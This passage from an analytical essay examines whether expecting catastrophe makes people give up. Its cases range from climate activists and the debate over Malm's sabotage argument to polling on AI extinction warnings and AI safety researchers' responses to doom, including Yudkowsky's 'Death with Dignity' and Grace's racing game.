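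The groups protected their work by keeping these doubts out of planning meetings. Some branches of Extinction Rebellion (XR), a protest movement that began in Britain in 2018, discussed how bad things would get only at informal or therapeutic gatherings, where people could share their despair. *Deciding whether it’s too late*, a study of a British climate organisation, likewise found that activists used separate spaces to cope with contradictory views of the future. As a result, they could pursue a different strategy from the one they thought most realistic.

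Some of the activists feared that they would stop if they believed catastrophe was inevitable. A Manchester activist told de Moor that their optimism might be a delusion, but an essential one, because "once you accept that something is too late" you give up on it. A member of Friends of the Earth in Malmö said that being active was perhaps a way of protecting oneself from the figures. If these people are right about themselves, they carried on partly by not letting themselves fully believe that catastrophe was inevitable, so their example doesn't show that campaigners can believe this and carry on regardless.

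The pattern is hard to explain with expected values alone because activists had mixed motives. De Moor attributes it partly to habit and identity, since people who have spent years trying to stop climate change may feel that preparing for it would be a betrayal. Many saw adaptation as defeatist or as an excuse for inaction. There were also practical reasons, as activists knew what cutting emissions involved but not which local dangers to prepare for, and small groups had too few volunteers to do both. De Moor agrees that there are good reasons to limit warming even if doing so only reduces the scale of the disaster.

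A few groups did change what they worked on. In the Sint-Andries neighbourhood of Antwerp, residents who had come to think that severe shocks were unavoidable planted greenery and replaced hard surfaces with soft ones to absorb heat and floodwater. The city supported the residents and had invited them to help design these measures. People who lose hope of preventing a danger may be much more likely to prepare for it if someone offers them something useful to do, though the Antwerp group had already been active for years.

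A more basic limitation of De Moor's interviews is that they missed people who had already given up. Suppose 300 of a movement's 1,000 members decide that it is too late, and 200 of those 300 leave. A researcher who arrives afterwards will meet 100 doomists among the 800 remaining members, all of them hard at work, and could easily conclude that the belief does no harm, even though it led a fifth of the original members to leave.

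Surveys of protesters have the same problem, because they leave out everyone who stayed at home. *Protest for a future II*, by De Moor, Uba and colleagues, covers participants in the Fridays for Future climate strikes of September 2019 in 19 cities. De Moor and Mattias Wahlström have reported that between 70% and 80% of Fridays for Future respondents took part from a sense of moral obligation. This suggests that many protesters would turn up even if the odds were poor, but people who feel obliged to act can also think that it will help.

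In an international survey of self-identified climate activists by Jean Léon Boucher and colleagues (2021), 27% of those who answered thought that climate change would lead to further mass extinctions, including the end of humanity, while 49% thought humanity still had a chance. The first view is much bleaker than mainstream climate science supports. The survey shows that some people who expect human extinction still call themselves activists, but not how much they do or how many others have stopped calling themselves activists.

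Some of the XR members Diana Stuart interviewed for a study published in 2020 said they had lost all hope. One told her that people who know how bad things are realise they have "nothing to lose", though experiments on political violence give this claim only mixed support. But Stuart found that the activists had mostly changed what they hoped for. Like the Antwerp gardeners, they had given up on one goal but not on all of them. They no longer expected to prevent severe disruption, but wanted to save what they still could.

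### Deep Adaptation

Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, made the best-known argument for changing the goal. In July 2018 he published *Deep Adaptation*, a paper arguing that climate change would soon cause societies to collapse. He considered collapse inevitable, catastrophe probable and human extinction possible but not certain. He released the paper through his university after an academic journal asked for major revisions. Hundreds of thousands of people downloaded it.

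Bendell asked readers to plan for collapse by considering what they most wanted to keep (resilience), what they had to let go of to avoid making matters worse (relinquishment), and what they could bring back from the past (restoration). Relinquishment might mean abandoning towns on vulnerable coasts, for example. In a chapter for XR's 2019 handbook, which de Moor quotes, Bendell wrote that bold emissions cuts were still necessary to reduce extinction and suffering, but that people must also prepare for what was now inevitable.

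He seems to have influenced XR's mood more than its aims. Seagrave (2023) writes that XR's founders based the movement on conveying how catastrophic climate breakdown would be, but also that it stresses acting before it is too late. It demanded that governments tell the truth, act now, and set up a citizens' assembly. The second demand included net zero emissions by 2025, an extremely ambitious target that would make little sense to people who had stopped trying to prevent anything.

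In July 2020 the website openDemocracy published a long critique of Bendell's paper by Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt. They argued that he had misread the science, for instance by treating a huge release of methane from the Arctic seabed as a much more immediate danger than most specialists do. They also argued that no result in climate science shows that societies must collapse, because collapse depends on how people respond. They thought the mistake was harmful because it could discourage people from fighting for emissions cuts that would still save many lives.

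The critics' point about collapse is the most important one. Even if Bendell had been right about every Arctic feedback, he would still have needed a reliable theory of how governments and food systems fail to show that collapse was inevitable, and nobody has one. Bendell replied that his critics had misrepresented him, and he issued a revised version of the paper that month. He still expected collapse, but his personal judgement is much weaker support for calling it "inevitable" than the original paper seemed to offer.

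Bendell has also disputed the claim that his view makes people passive. In *Let’s tell the moodsplainers they’re wrong and then get back to work* (2023), he complains that psychologists studying climate action have often treated people as consumers rather than politically engaged citizens, by asking whether they would recycle more if they thought it would save the planet. This is a fair criticism of some of the research, but not of the 2013 American survey, which asked about political action. However, many of the fatalists in that survey were probably sceptics rather than readers of Bendell.

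The two sides disagree partly because they define giving up differently. Bendell says that believing it is too late for some outcomes doesn't stop people from taking "positive social action", which could include growing food with neighbours or supporting refugees. His critics care mainly about emissions. Someone who leaves a campaign against a coal mine to start a community farm has given up by the critics' standard but not by Bendell's, and both descriptions are reasonable. The choice is better judged by whether the farm does more good than the campaign would have, which depends largely on whether collapse is as certain as Bendell thinks.

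### Sabotage as an answer to despair

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, takes a similar view of the danger but rejects the conclusion that it is too late. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), he argues that decades of peaceful protest have failed to stop companies from building fossil fuel infrastructure, and that the movement should be willing to damage or destroy it while taking care not to hurt anyone. In the last part of the book, he attacks despair, arguing that writers who tell people to accept their fate help bring about the outcome they predict, because warming continues only as long as people keep burning fossil fuels.

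This is close to Chrysippus's reply to the Idle Argument, since the catastrophe depends on what people do. Malm also thinks that catastrophe is very likely if protesters stay within the law ($p_L$) and less likely if some of them don't ($p_R$). He is radical because he thinks action can still work. Some Fridays for Future activists seem to reason similarly, since those who think the movement's protests are ineffective are more accepting of street occupations and property damage.

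For people who are not persuaded that there is still time, Malm points to the Warsaw Ghetto and suggests that resistance would be worthwhile even if all were lost. Like the defence of Müntzer's hopeless resistance, this argument gives no reason to prefer sabotage to other forms of defiance or to put workers and neighbours at risk. The Warsaw case also differs because the people there were fighting soldiers who had come to kill them.

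Malm's main case therefore has to rest on whether sabotage works, and for this he relies heavily on history. He argues that movements now known for peaceful protest, including those for women's votes and civil rights, benefited from more militant allies. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of the mainly non-violent campaigns they studied between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Malm objects that many of the "non-violent" campaigns had violent wings, which is a good reason not to treat the figures as proof that complete non-violence works best. But Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied this directly in 2015 and found that armed groups fighting alongside a non-violent campaign did not generally help it succeed and tended to reduce participation.

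These studies don't settle whether sabotage would reduce emissions. Most of the campaigns they cover aimed to remove a government or end an occupation, not to persuade an elected government to close its oil fields, and armed rebellion is far more violent than anything Malm recommends. Some campaigns may also have turned violent because they were already failing, so the violence may not have caused the failure.

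### Do radicals help or harm moderates?

Experiments can deal with that problem, though only for milder outcomes. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, which was radical in some versions and not in others. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only had radical aims. Although the description of the moderates was the same, they apparently seemed more reasonable by comparison, and participants then identified with them more.

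This is clear evidence that the contrast can help moderates when people read about both groups side by side. But the participants gave their opinions right after reading and had no reason to confuse the two groups. Outside an experiment, someone stuck behind a roadblock may blame "environmentalists" in general, and politicians who oppose climate policy have reason to encourage that.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) tested whether a disruptive protest can increase support for a more moderate group. In November 2022 members of Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects, repeatedly disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a week. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protests. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support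 it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

That rise corresponds to only about 37 people in the survey. Surveying the same people twice makes the rise less likely to be noise, but the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of the protests. The UN climate summit in Egypt began the same week, and people who followed the news more closely would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change. The researchers reported no comparable rise in support for climate policies, which both groups ultimately want.

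Groups that use radical tactics tend to become less popular themselves. In two studies described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded property and sprayed it with paint. The more extreme tactics damaged the activists' image, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. If half of the British sample read about each type of protest, the study could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, so a smaller backlash could have gone unnoticed.

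Earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme tactics reduce public support for the movements that use them. The results are compatible if people judge the radicals harshly but see the moderates as separate, and harder to reconcile if people see the movement as one group. Which view people take probably depends on how well they know the moderates and whether the moderates condemn the radicals.

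A movement's tactics can also affect how the wider public votes. Omar Wasow (2020) studied American protests of the 1960s and estimated that violent ones moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. Peaceful protests moved white voters towards the Democrats, especially when the police attacked the protesters. A moderate organisation could therefore gain members from a violent campaign while its cause loses an election.

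Even a campaigner who thinks catastrophe is certain unless protesters break the law has to weigh these effects. The gains Simpson and Ostarek found require a moderate group that people can support, and half of the British sample already supported Friends of the Earth before the motorway protests. A newer movement with no well-known moderates, such as the one against advanced AI, could face the backlash without these gains.

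## Do warnings of extinction raise public support for AI safety measures?

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction make people think it is more dangerous, but there is little evidence that they increase support for safety measures, and even less that they lead people to act. Many people already want governments to regulate AI, but few treat it as an urgent political issue. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, based on this survey and a later message test, that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead of extinction.

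### Jobs, children and extinction

The message test involved 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages chosen at random. From each set, they picked the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

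A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least persuasive about equally often. Jobs had the highest average score, all three messages about children did well, and weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive more often than most persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

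All four researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations (the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations). They don't seem to want to play down extinction, since they hope that rules prompted by everyday harms, such as safety testing before release, will also help to prevent catastrophe. But Seismic had already identified jobs and children as promising themes in earlier research, so they were testing a strategy they favoured. They also tested only three messages per theme, so a single unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Three different extinction messages might have done much better or worse.

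The larger problem is that a ranking can't show whether any message works. Suppose the jobs messages raised the share of people who sign a petition by five percentage points and the extinction messages by two. Extinction would come last even though it helped. It would also come last if the jobs messages raised signing by one point and the extinction messages lowered it by two. Respondents also had to guess what would move them to act, and Trippenbach and colleagues give a reason to doubt their guesses about jobs. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

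A much larger experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), supports that doubt. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who said that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one, or none. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points but had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition.

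Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only about 3% did so when they got a link at the end. Battiston and colleagues interviewed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, and by then the statements had no detectable effect on their policy views. Only the optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign, by 3 and 3.5 points respectively, although the paper's subtitle claims that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise.

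A warning about jobs, the most popular theme in the message test, changed opinions for a while but didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues didn't test a warning about extinction, so we can't tell whether it would have done worse.

### Does thinking about death put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

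Their first reason is based on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to this theory, awareness of death causes deep anxiety, which people control by defending their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

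In 1994, Greenberg and others asked some Americans to write about their own death. These people then showed a stronger preference than other participants for a person who praised the United States over one who criticised it. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) repeated this kind of experiment with 2,220 people in 21 laboratories. They couldn't reproduce the finding, whether or not the laboratories had help from the original researchers. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17.

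Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes many reanalyses of the same data, most of which gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, one with 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and one with 784 Americans online.

These failures don't refute the whole theory. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviews at least 643 studies of the effects of thinking about death, and the replications covered only a few of them. In *Using P-Curve to Find Evidential Value in the Terror Management Literature*, Benjamin, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a method for detecting whether a field has published only its successes, and concluded that the effect is real but much smaller than psychologists had believed. In a *Registered Replication Report* on a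 different experiment, 22 laboratories with 3,447 participants succeeded in prompting thoughts of death. But that is only the first step in the theory and doesn't show that such thoughts make anyone defensive.

Even a reliable effect would only weakly support the claim about AI, because being kinder to someone who praises your country is very different from ignoring a warning. A person who clings to their worldview might even want stricter rules, if it includes the belief that humans should stay in charge. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI.

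Some of their own examples also count against it. They report that internet searches surged after news stories linking chatbots to teenagers' suicides, and they count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that roused the public. The news stories and the film both remind people of death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 could imagine the danger because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This is plausible, but it supports their third reason, not the first. If it is right, campaigners can talk about extinction as long as they help people picture how it might happen.

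### What warnings of extinction change

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to read like *New York Times* articles, so that the texts differed in content but not in style.

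The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. Only the two figures in the first row and the 0.18 in the second are statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | 0.28 | Not asked | 0.25 |
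| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | 0.18 | Not asked | 0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | 0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 fits the critics' fear, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. If anything, reading about catastrophe made people slightly more worried about present harms too. In the third experiment, people thought present harms were much more likely than catastrophe.

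The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point. When participants in the third experiment answered the same question on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which is smaller relative to the scale and could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi also acknowledge that the question mixed up how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. They measured support for AI governance and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those results would be better evidence of whether such warnings help campaigners, but the main text of the paper doesn't report them.

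A longer warning may have a larger effect. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The event lasted about an hour and included questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event.

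People's average estimate of the probability of extinction, or of a similarly severe loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, an increase of about eleven people. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. If people automatically dismissed reminders of death, more of them should have become less worried.

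This is weak evidence about the general public, because people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title and already thought the risk was very high. The study had no comparison group. One of the researchers was the speaker, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. About 180 people attended, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second survey.

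One question in the survey is unusually useful. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are close to $p_0$, the probability of catastrophe without a serious effort to prevent it. They didn't ask for $p_1$, the probability with such an effort, so we can't tell whether the talk may only have convinced people that AI is dangerous or may also have made them feel that nothing can be done.

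### Do people who fear AI want more regulation?

People who see AI as dangerous are much keener to restrict it. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from mid-2023. They measured perceived risk using four statements, one that AI is likely to cause human extinction and three about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. For each extra point on this seven-point scale, people scored about half a point higher on support for slowing AI development and 0.6 points higher on support for bans, such as a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. These figures are adjusted for age, politics, trust and several other factors.

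On average, the most frightened people wanted the strongest measures. But the survey doesn't show that fear caused their support, since someone who dislikes AI will tend to agree both that it is harmful and that governments should ban it. The scale also doesn't distinguish people who fear extinction from people who fear a biased hiring program.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a similar pattern in a newer survey from seven countries. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. People chose a proposal that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than one that put innovation first. The preference was clear everywhere except China, where it was weaker and could be due to chance. Support for putting safety first was strongest among people who thought that AI was risky, that its effects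 on society were unpredictable, or that it would affect them personally.

Resigned people are hard to identify in this kind of survey, because someone who thinks no regulation will work still has to choose one of the two proposals. But respondents also rated each proposal separately, and even the less popular kinds scored above the midpoint on average. If many people had thought regulation was pointless, the ratings would probably have been lower. People can also think AI is unpredictable without being resigned, since not knowing what a technology will do is a good reason for caution.

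### Dangerous or unstoppable?

People can believe in technological inevitability, the idea that nobody can stop AI development, without believing that catastrophe is inevitable. The two beliefs should affect support for each kind of policy differently.

| Policy | For someone who thinks nobody can stop AI development | For someone who thinks nobody can prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A ban or slowdown | Little point, unless it buys time | Little point, unless it buys time |
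| Safety research and testing | At least as useful as before | Little point, unless it buys time |
| Help for people who lose their jobs | At least as useful as before | Useful for as long as people have left |

Believing that a technology is inevitable could lead people to support safety research instead of a ban, without making them care any less. A pollster who asked only about a ban would mistake this shift for resignation.

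The survey that Bullock and colleagues used comes close to measuring this belief. It included the question "Do you think that governments have the power to regulate the development of AI?" The researchers scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and they report a mean of 4.84 and a standard deviation of 2.47. If $y$ is the share who said yes and $n$ the share who said no, then

$$4 + 3(y-n) = 4.84 \quad\text{and}\quad 9(y+n) - 0.84^2 = 2.47^2$$

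This gives about 52% "yes", 24% "no" and 24% unsure. So in 2023, only about a quarter of Americans thought that governments lacked the power to regulate AI development. Some of them may still have thought that the companies could stop by themselves. Americans' trust in governments was much lower, averaging 3.09 out of 7. Similarly, in polls on climate change, more people say that humanity won't solve the problem than say that it can't.

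Bullock and colleagues combined this question with two others, on trust in governments and on whether governments can enforce AI rules effectively, to measure faith in governments. This measure had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). But people who have faith in governments also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust the companies want fewer restrictions. Among people who were equally worried and equally trusting of the companies and their technology, those with more faith in governments were somewhat more supportive of a slowdown (0.16 standard deviations for each standard deviation of faith) and of bans (0.12).

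This is what psychologists would expect if people support a measure partly because they think it will work. It might instead mean that people who trust governments like regulation of any kind. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI, so belief in governments' power may matter more than trust in them. However, the two surveys differ too much for us to be sure.

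Bullock and colleagues' data are public, so other researchers could look for resignation more directly. If resignation matters, perceived risk should be more strongly linked with support for regulation among people who think governments have the power to regulate AI than among people who don't.

Questions about whether AI itself is controllable are less useful, because a person can fear that AI will become uncontrollable and still think that parliament could forbid companies to build such systems. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023 that asked about this fear. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were adequate. But someone who calls the rules "not strict enough" may want stricter ones or may doubt that any rules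 would work.

There is also some evidence that people feel powerless. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in Seismic's research saw AI as something that happens to them, and that this added to their sense of grievance. In the same research, 42% thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they do. People who feel powerless may give up, but may also get angry and want a government to do what they can't.

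### Did opinion change in 2026?

Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from 2023 to 2025 in which the share of people concerned about losing control of AI stayed around 60%, despite heavy publicity about extinction. All the surveys described above predate the AI security incidents and insider warnings of July to September 2026, so they can't show whether those events changed people's minds.

To find out, a pollster would need answers to the same three questions from before and after that summer: how worried people are, whether they want more regulation, and whether they think anyone can still control AI. If worry rose but demand for regulation didn't, people might have become resigned, or most of those open to regulation might already have supported it. Interviewing the same people twice would help, because otherwise a rise in both hopelessness and demand for regulation could come from two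 different groups.

Even then, the comparison couldn't show what caused any change. Between the two surveys by Battiston and colleagues, Donald Trump won the US presidential election and the German government collapsed. People's views on AI in 2026 might likewise have changed because of job losses, an election campaign or their own use of it.

### Testing whether hopelessness matters

An experiment could isolate the cause, but no published experiment seems to have varied whether people think an AI catastrophe is preventable. The studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Battiston and colleagues varied what people read about the effects of AI, but no participant read that it was too late to act.

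A suitable experiment would give each participant two short texts. The first would explain to half the participants how AI could cause extinction, while the other half would read about an unrelated subject. The second text would come in three versions. One would argue that governments can stop companies from building dangerous AI, for example because only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Another would argue that competition makes AI unstoppable but that researchers can still make it safe. The last would argue that nobody can stop AI or make it safe. All three could quote experts who hold these views, so the experimenters wouldn't have to deceive anyone.

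Participants would then estimate the probability of catastrophe if companies proceed unimpeded ($p_0$) and if governments and researchers make a serious effort to prevent it ($p_1$), which would show whether the texts had worked. The researchers would measure support for a slowdown and for safety research separately. They would also let participants donate part of their payment, because few of the people who promised to sign a petition did so. They would interview everyone again a few months later.

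If hopelessness causes resignation, the extinction text should raise support for a slowdown among people who read that governments can stop AI, but not among people who read that nothing can be done. Suppose support rises by 6.7 points among the first set of readers, the same as for the warning about jobs, and doesn't change among the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of the six groups, or 9,600 in total, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. But if the text saying that nothing can be done convinced only half its readers, the difference would shrink to about 3.4 points and the researchers would need four times as many people.

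The extinction text might instead raise support equally in every group, even though the second text changed what people thought was possible. That would suggest people back regulation for reasons other than its chance of success, such as wanting to hold the companies responsible.

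## How does expecting doom affect people who work on AI?

AI safety researchers have argued openly about what to do if their work is hopeless. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, wrote in "Death with Dignity" that humanity would not solve the alignment problem (how to make very capable AI systems do what people intend). He thought the chance of survival was so small that he wrote it as 0%.

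Yudkowsky did not tell his readers to stop, but he worried that they would lose heart, because doubling a very small chance of survival still leaves almost none. He therefore suggested a goal they could reach, helping humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the log-odds of survival, so a project can count for as much when the odds are terrible as when they are even. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance, and that Yudkowsky changed the goal because this reaction is hard to change.

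The new goal of dignity helps a researcher choose between two safety projects, but it obscures how little either might achieve. Someone choosing between safety research and malaria prevention needs to know how many lives each is likely to save, which dignity doesn't measure.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. This roughly fits the logistic curve, on which effort achieves most at even odds. His case also shows that people can exhaust themselves without despairing, since he did so while he was still fairly hopeful.

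### The warning against desperate measures

Yudkowsky anticipated that an essay like this could encourage reckless schemes, and he gave several reasons against them. One is that people who tell themselves "we're dead unless this works, so let's assume it works" usually do it more than once. If they make three such assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, the world they are planning for has only a 0.8% chance of being real.

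He also thought that in a field this new, a plan that looks 40% likely to work has practically no chance, because something unforeseen will go wrong. He wrote that he would not give up his ethics for a plan that would fail. Desperate schemes also take people and money from work that would matter if the situation turned out better than expected. Lying to gain support would destroy the trust people would then need to cooperate.

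These are good arguments against most desperate schemes, but they partly depend on being sure that the scheme will fail. Yudkowsky called himself relatively safe to be around because he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would actually save the world, and he was confident that no such act existed. A reader who shares his view of the danger but is more confident in their own plan may not feel bound by these arguments. Yudkowsky admitted that he had failed to teach some of his admirers this restraint, but he still preferred speaking plainly to staying silent.

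### Playing to win a losing game

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked the attitude. Yudkowsky's essay had appeared on 1 April, but Ladish took it seriously because he had heard him make nearly all the same claims on other days. He objected that "dying with dignity" makes most people think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plans for one of them to turn up. In AI safety, this would mostly mean looking for outs, such as new alignment methods or policies that buy time.

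Some readers replied that nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, unlike a card player, who knows what is in the deck. Someone who bets everything on one way could ruin others they never noticed. One reader added that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to invent than one that solves the problem, so a few misguided people could do more harm than many useful people do good. Ladish thought the shortage of good plans was a bigger problem, and that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that still managed to release nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

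He had a little evidence that pessimism discourages people. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had made them less motivated. One reader of the original essay said its goal amounted to giving up, and another said it had made them cry. A third wrote that it had finally persuaded them to work on alignment, because they could no longer expect the experts to solve it. Another found the prospect of dying soon motivating, unless the chance of success was exactly 0%, in which case they would probably go into art.

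The last reply fits the difference Laurin and colleagues found between likely and certain restrictions. But all these replies come from people who chose to read and discuss a long essay about doom, so they can't show how common each reaction is.

One of Yudkowsky's own colleagues noted in the discussion that most people working full-time on alignment gave a far lower probability of doom than he did. Yudkowsky told people who hoped he was wrong that mistakes about rocketry usually make the rocket explode sooner, not fly better. That may be true, but when the chance of survival is near zero, even rare good surprises would raise it.

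### From dignity to a worldwide halt

In the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that if Google DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. On this view, it is useless for one or two companies to stop, but it might help if all of them did. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would try to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI believed that nothing less would save humanity, and it had come to put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also called for an international halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

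Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is almost certain without a serious effort ($p_0$) but less likely if governments agree to stop ($p_1$). Their prediction is conditional, like the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it isn't fatalism. Their position resembles conditional inevitability, except that Duleba wrote of persuading the major powers, not replacing them. It therefore gives people a reason to campaign within the law.

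However, someone could agree that only a worldwide halt would work but be sure that governments will never accept one, and so still think doom is nearly certain. The same book could lead one reader to write to a politician and another to give up, depending on whether they think governments can be persuaded.

### If someone will build it anyway

People can also use inevitability as a reason to build AI. They argue that somebody will create superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) whatever they do, and that it had better be them because they would be more careful. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. According to The Korea Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate and the industry would become less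 safe. This argument against pausing alone leaves open whether the companies could all pause together.

The argument for joining the race also assumes that joining doesn't make the race much more dangerous. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the competition makes both companies hurry, adding six percentage points to each risk, the average is 21%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

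Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, challenged the idea that somebody will always build a valuable technology. People have held back human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power out of caution or for ethical reasons. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. AI probably offers companies and armies more than any of these, so the pressure to build it is stronger, but her examples show that people have sometimes resisted such pressure. She also noticed a double standard among people who thought they might be able to design a safe superintelligence but dismissed persuading others to slow down as too ambitious.

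Grace used a simple game to ask when racing makes sense. Two players each decide whether to build AI, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes all ten of the other's units. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose ten units in a catastrophe instead. Your average result is:

| | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You don't build | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

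In this game, each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does, so the belief that someone will build it anyway can be self-fulfilling. Neither builds if both expect restraint, but if each expects the other to build, both do, and each ends up six units worse off.

With these payoffs, a player does best to build regardless of what the rival does if the probability of doom is below 45%, and never to build if it is above 90%. But Grace made the numbers up, and acknowledged that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If each player loses 100 units from extinction instead of ten, the lower threshold falls to about 8%, while the upper one stays at 90%. A player who puts the risk between those thresholds should then build only if they expect their rival to.

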